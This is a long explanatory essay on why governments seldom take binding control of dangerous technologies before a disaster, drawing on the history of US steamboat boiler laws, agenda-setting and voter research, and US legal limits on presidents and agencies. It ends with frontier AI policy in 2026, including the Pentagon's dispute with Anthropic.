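# Why states rarely take control of dangerous technologies before a crisis

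## What state control means and what counts as acting before a crisis

State control of a technology is any binding power of a government over who may develop, release or use it. It ranges from a duty to report defects to public ownership of the factories. Governments now hold such powers over aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors, explosives and many other dangerous technologies. In the best-known cases, they took these powers after the technology had killed people or when a war began, and seldom because someone had forecast the danger. Scholars disagree about why this happens, and some doubt that it is the rule. The dispute has become more pressing with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build.

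Much of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms. "Control" covers very different powers, and whether a government acted "before a crisis" depends on which crisis is meant.

### Degrees of control

The mildest form is disclosure, where a firm must give the government certain information but is otherwise free to act as it likes. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) describes a US steamboat law of 1852 that required engineers and pilots to report any known defect in their vessel or risk losing their licences. Compulsory testing is a step further, and the same law required inspectors to test each boiler with water at one and a half times the pressure it would be allowed to carry in service. The law also included licensing, under which nobody may act without prior permission. An engineer could not work on a passenger steamer until local inspectors had judged him fit, and they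 could later revoke his licence.

A stop order is a binding government order to halt the development, release or use of a product. Hanna recounts in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* that when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the Navy took over about 50 commercial radio stations and closed all the others, including amateur stations. Under direction of production, a stronger form of control, the government decides what a firm makes or how it runs. The wartime seizure of the US railroads in December 1917 belongs in this category because the private companies kept title to their assets throughout, although people often cite it as a case of public ownership. The radio industry is a better example of public ownership, since the Navy bought installations and patents outright from two large companies, Federal Telegraph and American Marconi,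 in 1918.

This ranking is only rough, since a firm may well prefer being bought at a good price to being ordered to close. Higher on the scale, the state takes over more of the firm's decisions, and it can take over most of them without a change of owner. The inspectors of 1852, for example, owned no boats but could keep a steamer from carrying passengers by refusing it a certificate.

Some analysts of AI policy distinguish total nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of the AI companies or their laboratories, from soft nationalization, in which it gradually gains control by monitoring the laboratories, limiting large-scale research, vetting customers, setting security rules, restricting staff and perhaps taking a shareholding. They expect the US government to choose soft nationalization and treat ownership as a last resort. The laboratories are closely tied to some of the largest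 corporations in the world, which would fight a takeover in the courts. And a government worried about national security mostly wants a say over particular uses of AI, which it can get without owning the companies.

One objection is that these obstacles matter only while officials are moderately worried. A government that really believed superintelligence would decide the future of civilization would find a way around the legal obstacles, and enough soft powers combined would be hard to distinguish from ownership anyway. The US railroads give this objection some support. They made up about a twelfth of the economy in 1917, by the estimate Hanna cites, and the government still took control of them. But it settled for control without ownership, which is roughly what the forecast would lead one to expect.

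### Four moments of action

A government can take control before a technology has done any harm, after a near miss, after a disaster, or in war.

Before a technology causes any harm, officials have only forecasts, experiments and demonstrations to go on. The most persuasive evidence of this kind is likely to be a capability jump, a sudden and publicly visible rise in what the technology can do, without an accident. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is slightly stronger evidence. It shows that a disaster is possible, but people can still argue that the safeguards worked. Control that a government imposes at either point is anticipatory because it comes before the technology has caused the serious harm that the control is meant to prevent. Control that comes after such harm is reactive.

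Besides adding evidence, a disaster can act as a focusing event, a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws the public's and officials' attention to a problem at the same time. This may open what political scientists call a policy window, a short period when a law can pass because a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. If no proposal is ready, attention may fade before anyone has drafted one.

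In wartime, by contrast, a state takes control of a technology to use it or to deny it to an enemy, and it makes little difference whether the technology has hurt anyone. President Woodrow Wilson, for example, used a wartime power in the Radio Act of 1912 to close radio stations on the day the United States declared war in 1917, for reasons unrelated to any harm radio had done.

Anticipatory and reactive control can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an accident kills ten people and the legislature responds with a rule to prevent an accident that could kill ten thousand. The rule is reactive for the small accident and anticipatory for the large one. The definitions therefore apply to the particular harm a control is meant to prevent, and they use the date the power became binding rather than the date of the first warning.

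One exploratory count covers about 27 important technologies in the United States, from the automobile of 1886 to the present. It found that the US government controlled about 28 percent of them from the start, alone or with others. The share was 35 percent for technologies from the period of the world wars and the Cold War, and 19 percent for those from peacetime. These figures deserve very little weight. There are only 12 peacetime cases, and reclassifying two of them as government-controlled would eliminate the difference. The list also omits the gene-editing method CRISPR and dates inventions at inconsistent stages. Because "wartime" is in effect a stretch of the twentieth century, other features of those decades could explain the gap.

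The count is also narrower than state control. It includes a technology only if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and first use, so it leaves out ordinary regulation. The compilers chose technologies for their importance, whether or not they were dangerous. A single detailed case is more useful for understanding when a government steps in to restrain a dangerous technology.

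### Steamboat boilers, 1816 to 1852

Boiler explosions led to the first federal safety law in the United States. Robert Fulton's steamboat began running on the Hudson in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in June 1816, aboard the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the Philadelphia city council appointed a panel in 1817. The panel could not work out why boilers exploded, but it recommended testing them and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. The council sent the advice to the state legislature, which ignored it. Congress put both measures into law 35 years later.

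Meanwhile, steamboat travel grew. Estimates in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) imply that travel on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) rose from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to nearly 600 million in 1838. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York Harbor and killed 13 people. A bill reached the House of Representatives but failed because other business crowded it out. Explosions reportedly killed another 273 people between 1825 and 1830. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but some of these laws required little, and none could cover boats that crossed state lines, as most did.

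In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the House asked the Secretary of the Treasury, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Steamboat owners and officers refused to help his two investigators. Ingham then learned that the Franklin Institute, a society of mechanics and scientists in Philadelphia, was already studying such explosions but lacked money for experiments, and he offered to pay for them. The first list of experiments came to about 1,500 dollars, and historians generally treat this funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

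The grant mattered because nobody agreed on why boilers exploded. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that cold water pumped into a red-hot boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Western boatmen believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team built test boilers, including a glass one so that they could watch the water, and blew others up in a quarry outside the city. They found that the water did not break down into hydrogen, that adding water lowered the pressure, and that a slow build-up of steam could burst a boiler as thoroughly as a quick one. Meanwhile, another group measured how heat weakened iron and copper. The House received the reports in 1836 and 1837, with proposals for inspection, minimum standards and penalties,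 but did not act on them.

Many members of Congress disliked the idea of regulation, but there is little sign that they thought it unlawful. The Supreme Court had settled in 1824, in *Gibbons v. Ogden*, that Congress could regulate navigation between states. The historian John G. Burke, who wrote the standard account of the episode in 1966, argued that Americans of the time accepted a government that helped industry and rejected one that restrained it. Mashaw checked his evidence and found it rather weak. A House committee did remark briefly in 1832 that it saw no authority for Congress to prescribe how vessels should be built, but it spent most of its report on the science and proposed a licensing bill anyway. Burke also wrote that the owners told Ingham's investigators the government had no right to interfere, and Invention & Technology repeats the story, but Ingham's own letter to Congress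 mentions only that they would not cooperate.

Presidents Andrew Jackson and Martin Van Buren both asked for a steamboat safety law, and the Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House did not. On April 25, the *Moselle* exploded just above Cincinnati. Sources differ widely on the death toll. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, gives 81 and Langlois and colleagues give 151, while the estimate in *Invention & Technology* of more than 300 aboard and 117 survivors implies over 180. The Steamboat Act of 1838 became law ten weeks after the explosion. The explosions of 1824 and 1830 had also caused an outcry, but neither led to a statute. The *Moselle* exploded when a bill had already passed one chamber, which makes the 1838 act a clear example of a policy window.

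The Act was a poor law. It required boiler inspections every six months but did not say what inspectors should look for. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who earned their living from the five-dollar fees that owners paid for each inspection, and an owner who expected trouble in one district could try another. No agency enforced the Act. Congress relied on the threat of lawsuits and of manslaughter charges against negligent crews, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first ten years. Nine ended in conviction, and in six of those the defendants later had their penalties reduced or cancelled. One of the Act's few technical rules required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which may have set off some explosions.

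Pressure for a better law built up almost at once. In 1840 a U.S. Senate committee reported that the past year's accidents gave "ample reason for some more effective legislation", and it recommended many of the technical rules that Congress adopted twelve years later. Steamboat owners pushed back with a petition the same year, complaining that steamboats were getting steadily safer and that far more people died on sailing ships.

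Langlois and colleagues found that boiler deaths on the western rivers fell from 0.47 per million person-miles in 1838 to 0.16 in 1850. But traffic nearly tripled between those years, so the number of people killed fell only slightly, from roughly 280 to roughly 260 when calculated from their figures. A writer in Scientific American later recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before 1852, as it must have seemed to newspaper readers.

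The Act of 1852 replaced fees and lawsuits with an inspectorate. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who met as a board, wrote rules and heard appeals. Local inspectors tested boilers under pressure, licensed engineers and pilots, and could refuse a boat its certificate, though they had to give their reasons in writing. They now drew a salary, and the fees went to the Treasury. The board had issued a substantial set of regulations before the law took effect in January 1853.

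Langlois and colleagues could detect no effect of the 1838 Act on explosions or deaths, but both fell sharply below trend after the 1852 law. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per person-mile averaged a little over a third of the rate that the earlier trend predicted. New equipment may explain part of the drop. Just before 1852, boats were adopting a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boilers at the dock, where most explosions happened, and better water gauges arrived at about the same time. The economists found no break in the trend when they tested 1848 or 1850 instead, which favours the law as the explanation but doesn't rule out the pump. Their paper is also a first draft and covers only the western rivers. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that an inspectorate with real powers saved many lives, and that Congress could have created something close to it in the 1830s.

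### Why it took so long

Writers offer five main explanations for late control, and the history of steamboats illustrates all of them to some extent. The simplest is that officials act on what they and their voters notice. The House ignored the Franklin Institute's reports but acted after the *Moselle* exploded, and White attributes the law solely to fear of sudden, random death. A government may also lack the legal power to act until a crisis gives it that power, although on Mashaw's reading Congress had the power from 1824 and did not use it.

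The steamboat owners' silence and their petition both show industry resistance. Such resistance tends to grow with entrenchment, the build-up of investment, users and dependence that makes a technology harder to control later. Yet by 1852 western owners were asking for a new inspection system, partly because they wanted the government to pay for it. Acting early can also damage a government's legitimacy, because people may lose trust in it or reject its authority if they see the action as unjustified. The steamboat evidence for this is thin, and the closest example is the committee of 1832 that drafted a bill and then declined to push for it. The last explanation is uncertainty. A government that does not understand a danger may do better to wait and learn more, since acting confidently on a mistaken view can do harm, as the safety-valve rule of 1838 shows.

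Another view, opposed to all five explanations, is that there is less to explain than people think. States may have controlled dangerous technologies in advance fairly often, in cases that hardly anyone remembers because no disaster followed. The steamboat case doesn't settle this, because although two presidents and a majority of the Senate wanted a law before the *Moselle* exploded, boilers had by then been killing people for more than twenty years.

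## First explanation: governments act on what voters and officials notice

Governments have far more problems than they can deal with at once, and they will not pass a law about a danger that nobody in power is thinking about, however good the warnings are. Forecasts rarely get the attention that disasters do, so control comes late. For example, the steamboat bill of 1824 failed because other business crowded it out.

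### Streams and thresholds

The political scientist John Kingdon gave this view its best-known form in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Over several years in the late 1970s, he interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy to learn why some subjects came up for decision while others never did. He concluded that three largely independent processes, or "streams", run at the same time. In the problem stream, officials learn from statistics, complaints or a disaster that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices draft proposals and revise them for years, often before anyone has a use for them. In the politics stream, elections, new appointments and changes in the public mood alter what leaders are willing to work on. A policy window opens when somebody joins all three streams.

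A disaster changes the problem stream and usually the politics stream too, but somebody must already have written the bill. The Senate had already passed one when the *Moselle* exploded in 1838, and Congress had been considering a drug bill for years when a poisonous medicine prompted the US drug law of 1938. A forecast has a much weaker effect because it enters only the problem stream, where officials already have many other forecasts and no easy way to rank them.

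Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, explained the timing in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A government's specialist offices can follow hundreds of issues at once, but its leaders can take up only a few. Small groups of officials, committee members and firms handle the rest and adjust policy slightly from year to year. Warnings that call for larger changes mostly go unanswered and build up until the issue reaches the national leadership. Policy then changes a great deal in a short time. They later pointed to US budgets, where most programmes change very little in most years, a few change enormously, and there are fewer medium-sized changes than a steady response to events would produce.

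A simple example shows how a threshold makes rules change in jumps. Suppose the rules for a spreading technology start at the right strictness, but the strictness needed rises by 2 points a year. Legislators are busy and take up the subject only when the pressure on them reaches 10. Without accidents, the pressure equals the gap between the current and needed strictness. It rises to 2, 4, 6 and 8 over the first four years, and the rules stay the same. In the fifth year it reaches 10, and legislators tighten the rules by 10 points at once. A government with unlimited attention would have tightened them by 2 points every year.

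An accident could also raise the pressure by 5 points for a single year. If it happens in year 1, the pressure reaches 7 and the public forgets about the accident. If it happens in year 3, the pressure reaches 11 and the law arrives two years early. Legislators may also overshoot. If they respond to the pressure rather than the actual gap, they will tighten the rules by 11 points when 6 would have been enough.

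The steamboat record fits this pattern reasonably well, and American policy on terrorism after the attacks of September 2001 fits it even better. Worldwide deaths from terrorism showed no clear trend around that time, yet by 2009 the US government was spending about five times as much on domestic counterterrorism as it had in 2001. Public fear returned to its earlier level over the following decade, but most of the spending remained, falling from a peak of 2.2 percent of the federal budget in 2008 to 1.8 percent in 2017.

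The account's weakness is that nobody can measure the pressure or the threshold beforehand. We can only infer whether an accident crossed the threshold from whether a law followed, so the account fits either outcome. It needs some independent evidence about what voters and officials respond to.

### What voters reward at elections

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each vote. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood-control works and emergency training. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so the result could not be due only to some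 counties being more Republican or more prone to floods.

Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's share of the vote there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimate was, if anything, slightly negative.

Healy and Malhotra calculated that preparedness spending, which voters ignored, was the better investment. They found that counties with 1 percent more of it over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105 percent less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, counted as the three years before an election, so 1 percent more spending saved about $49.4 million and cost about $6.7 million. Each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within one cycle. Because protection lasts beyond one cycle, they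 estimated the total value of each dollar at about $15, after allowing for 4 percent interest and 6 percent annual depreciation.

The famous $15 figure is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about $3 to about $27. It is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the best unfunded project would probably return less. Even the bottom of the range would justify spending more on preparedness, though. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

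Relief spending rose with disaster damage, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly over the same three years. A flood gets officials' attention, but the easiest response is to send money to the victims, which does nothing to prepare for the next flood.

Healy and Malhotra also found that only direct payments to individuals won votes, while collective relief such as debris removal won none. Voters who reward a cheque but not a cleared street are favouring private money over shared benefits, which is a different failing from being "myopic". Delayed credit does not seem to explain the neglect of preparedness either, because voters also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term. However, Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard about the projects.

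### What voters say they want

Surveys show much stronger public support for preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent who received no extra information gave 48 percent to preparedness, whereas the federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness.

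The survey also included an experiment in which a randomly chosen group read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave about $5 million more to preparedness than people who had not read this, who gave about $44 million on average. Ignorance of the benefits therefore explains some of the reluctance, although such a large saving might have been expected to change people's answers more.

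Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through disasters did not support preparedness more than other people did, whether the researchers measured exposure by respondents' own accounts or by damage records for their counties. This fits poorly with the attention view. Patient people did support preparedness more. If disasters lead to control, they may do so mainly by changing what officials work on rather than what the people affected want.

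Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenged the idea of the myopic voter in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for their plans. Extra spending on prevention improved a governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief.

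Before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30 percent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words, nearly as many as the 33 percent who brought up relief. This suggests that people were not just choosing the respectable answer. Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with about 75 percent of all state referendums put to them by legislatures. This is weak support, since one more defeat would have taken the rate below average and some of the votes came soon after a disaster.

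Politicians seem to think voters care less about disaster preparedness than voters say they do. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) told people what their state spent on disasters and what past disasters had cost it. Gilens and colleagues report that respondents wanted, on average, about six times the current spending on both preparedness and relief. People often ask for more of everything in surveys, so the multiple may not mean much. The finding about legislators is more telling. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, and they are readier to spend on it.

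### Voters or politicians

Short said that officials are wrong to assume voters will ignore or punish spending on prevention, provided that the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation. He was quoted in *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, a summary of the Gilens paper from his university, Georgia Tech.

This goes a little further than the evidence, because officials may be wrong about what voters want and still be right about what wins elections. People judging an imaginary governor are told what he spent on prevention, but a real governor doesn't come with that description. Healy and Malhotra measured votes in real elections, where most people probably knew nothing about the local flood works. Taken together, the two bodies of work most likely show that voters want prevention but seldom find out whether they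 are getting it, and that politicians who think nobody cares have little reason to tell them.

If so, politicians' beliefs and thin news coverage are more to blame than voters' values. An experiment by Mullin and Hansen (2022), which Gilens and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Local officials who learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure behind a flood became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase. The experiment tested how officials respond when they know the press is watching, which is close to what the attention view describes.

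All this research concerns public spending on natural hazards or disease. No manufacturer loses business when a government builds a flood wall, so the findings probably overstate how easily public support for prevention would lead to control of an industry.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

By November 2026, American voters were paying a lot of attention to AI, even though no AI accident had killed large numbers of people. In an exit poll for that month's congressional elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) saw the election as an apparent mandate for lawmakers to deal with AI.

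AI was one large concern among several. Nearly nine in ten voters said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). The 56 percent figure combines AI with data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. A person can object to a data center because of the noise without having an opinion about whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

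Local costs seem to have been the bigger part of the objection to data centers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent of whom opposed construction in their own community. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry, and presumably only some of those had catastrophe in mind. Because respondents were asked about data centers, the survey cannot show how many of them also worry about AI itself.

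The two concerns do overlap. Most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good, and these voters tended to oppose a data center nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But "more harm than good" covers lost jobs and fake videos as well as the loss of control over a powerful system.

Voters acted on what they had noticed. By Talking Points Memo's count, they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centers, including an outright ban on construction in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Voters imposed these binding controls quickly, but the controls apply to buildings, so Ohio's ban does not stop a company from training a dangerous model in Texas and offering it to customers in Ohio. The votes are good evidence that governments regulate the things people notice. They also suggest that attention to one part of a technology may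 do little about a different and possibly larger danger from it.

### Attention without alarm

One exploratory analysis raises some doubt that fear drives regulation, although Kingdon's focusing events are usually bad news. The analysis combined a worldwide database of news articles from 2015 to 2025 with Google search data and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events for AI and nuclear energy. Regulatory events on AI rose from 0.15 to 1 a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The same period had the most favourable sustained coverage of AI in the data and the largest jump in searches.

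Search interest seemed to matter more than news coverage. Once the analysis accounted for searches, the amount of coverage did not improve predictions of regulation. Searches predicted more favourable coverage, but not the reverse. Officials may therefore respond to a technology's prominence even when few people fear it.

The evidence for this is weak. The statistical tests could not show whether attention leads to regulation or whether new products, public interest and new laws were all rising together. Most of the change also comes from a single product launch. The list includes regulatory events of any kind, so the sevenfold rise is a poor measure of how much binding control governments gained.

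Baumgartner and Jones argued that a wave of enthusiasm for a technology tends to create institutions that promote it, and that a later wave of criticism can break those institutions up. Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s the US government made a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and critics attacked this arrangement for much of the next two decades. If AI follows a similar course, rules from the enthusiastic years after 2022 may be friendlier to the industry than rules that come out of the angrier politics of 2026.

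### When attention is already high

According to the attention view, a sufficiently prominent danger will reach the top of the agenda, and by late 2026 AI had done so. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of their candidates had campaigned on data centers. Yet Lau and colleagues found that a month later it was still unclear what form any federal action would take. Some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take business away from their own committees. The Democrat rewriting a leading bipartisan bill on frontier models was considering going ahead without her Republican co-author.

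Kingdon's scheme can accommodate this. The problem was prominent, but there were many competing proposals, and one party was about to run Congress while the other held the White House. But this explanation mostly restates the difficulty. Attention gave politicians a reason to act but left them to argue over who should act and what the law should require. Public concern would be of little use to an official who had to deal with a dangerous model before Congress finished arguing, unless a law already allowed him to order a company to stop.

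## Second explanation: governments lack the legal power until a crisis supplies it

Even an official who is sure a product is dangerous cannot order a company to stop selling it unless a law gives him that power. Legislatures usually write such laws about dangers they already know, so the laws tend not to cover new technologies. According to this explanation, states take control late because legislatures pass the missing law only when a disaster or war occurs.

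In 1937, for example, an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to seize a drug just for being unsafe. It could seize this one only because the medicine was labeled an "elixir", a word for medicines that contain alcohol, and contained none.

### What lawful control needs

A government needs four things before it can lawfully control a technology: a statute that covers it, an agency with the right to inspect it and staff who understand it, a legal trigger (the facts that allow the agency to act), and a remedy, such as a stop order, that will hold up when the company sues. The steamboat law of 1852 had all four, but the 1838 law had no agency to enforce it.

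The US government had little legal power over frontier AI in late 2026. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but only when companies agree. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a presidential order of June 2026 that rejected licensing and instead invited companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Soon afterwards the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict one of its Claude models. The Cairo Review concluded that it was still unclear who had the authority to decide whether a frontier model should be released. Some members of Congress want to settle this by creating a power to issue stop orders.

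### Limits on an American president

A president who finds a gap in the law may try to act anyway. In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to close most of the country's steel mills, and President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take them over. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

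Later courts have relied mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. When Congress has said nothing, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where his power depends on the circumstances. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this category.

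A presidential order to halt the training of an AI model, with no statute behind it, would probably fall in the zone of twilight. Its legal basis might be weaker still if Congress had recently considered and rejected such a power, as it had before the steel case. A failed attempt to pass a stop-order law could therefore leave a president with a weaker legal case than no attempt.

*Youngstown* fits poorly with the idea that a crisis supplies the power, because the country was at war and Truman still lost. He also had a lawful alternative in a 1950 statute that let him requisition property, but his lawyers told the Court that its procedure was too cumbersome for the emergency.

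The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, normally at market value. This applies even to temporary takeovers. The government took control of coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court ordered it to pay for some of the losses that one mine, Pewee Coal, had suffered during the takeover. The government may owe nothing, however, if it only closes a business. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to shut so that their miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The Court held in 1958 that the owners were owed nothing, because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. By that reasoning, the government could probably halt an AI model temporarily without paying, but it would have to pay market value to acquire a laboratory. It is less clear whether it would owe compensation for a permanent ban that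 left a company's property worthless.

The Supreme Court has also tightened the limits on federal agencies in recent years. Under the "major questions doctrine", which the Court first named in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. General wording in an old statute is not enough. The Court had already struck down a national ban on evictions in 2021, which health officials had based on a 1944 law about the spread of disease. In January 2022 it blocked a rule that would have required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or regularly tested for Covid-19. The pandemic had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans by then, but the Court did not accept that the emergency gave the agencies these powers.

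Tobacco regulation shows how long such a gap can last. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, when smoking was killing roughly 400,000 Americans a year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that authority, and Congress did not grant it until 2009. The lack of legal power delayed control, but no sudden crisis prompted Congress to supply it.

### The Defense Production Act

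The statute Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It is still the closest thing the United States has to a general power over private industry. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the Act's seven original parts expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. A president therefore cannot use the Act today to take ownership of an AI company.

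Title I lets the government place "rated orders", which a company must fill before its other customers' orders. In December 2026, the Interior Department issued procedures for rated energy orders. Firms must accept rated orders, with some exceptions, and wilful violation is a crime, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

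An agency could probably use a rated order to get priority access to a model that a laboratory already sells, but getting a different model would be harder. The Commerce Department's rules, which cover most industrial goods, let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A laboratory could argue that a model stripped of its usual restrictions is a product it does not sell. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of such a laboratory, notes that it is unclear whether the Act can compel a company to make new products, even ones as simple as masks. AI models add a difficulty because the government cannot specify exactly what the training should produce.

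Title I also covers allocation, which means directing where materials, services and facilities go. To control the civilian market in a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Advanced chips might well qualify. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to stop making something or to use its facilities for something else. In April 2020 the government used allocation to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

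On paper, this power is the closest thing in the Act to a stop order, but Congress wrote Title I to secure supplies for national defence. A government that needed a company's chips for military work would have a reasonable case for diverting them. If it wanted to stop a training run because the model was dangerous, the company's lawyers would surely argue that Congress had never clearly authorized using a supply law for that purpose.

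Title III provides money through loans, purchases and promises to buy. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration invoked the Act in autumn 2026 to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production. Such spending could help build data centers, but it could not restrain anyone.

Title VII contains the power that the government has used on AI developers, the power to demand information. President Joe Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, large computing clusters and safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act allowed it. A later president could reissue it quickly. Title VII also gives competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they make joint plans under government supervision,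 which could help if AI laboratories wanted to agree on safety measures.

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing it. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the second lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new rated contracts. Congress then extended the Act to September 30, 2026. In early September the president signed a stopgap funding law, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of it (2026) included a further extension. The Act now appears to run until December 11, the date GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) gives for the end of funding under that law. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap, to March 31. The provision on joint plans is one of a few that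 do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026 the government threatened to use the Act against an AI company. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US military, including for classified work, on the condition that the government not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier having a veto.

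In February the department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms and supply Claude. It never did so, and instead declared Claude too risky to buy. On March 3 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, Section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The designations let the department bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

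The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, and the judge found no good evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge also called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The court held that punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government's plans for AI violated its right to free speech. The judge permanently barred the department from enforcing the designation.

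On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a system, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it, so the majority did not require proof that Anthropic was hostile. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

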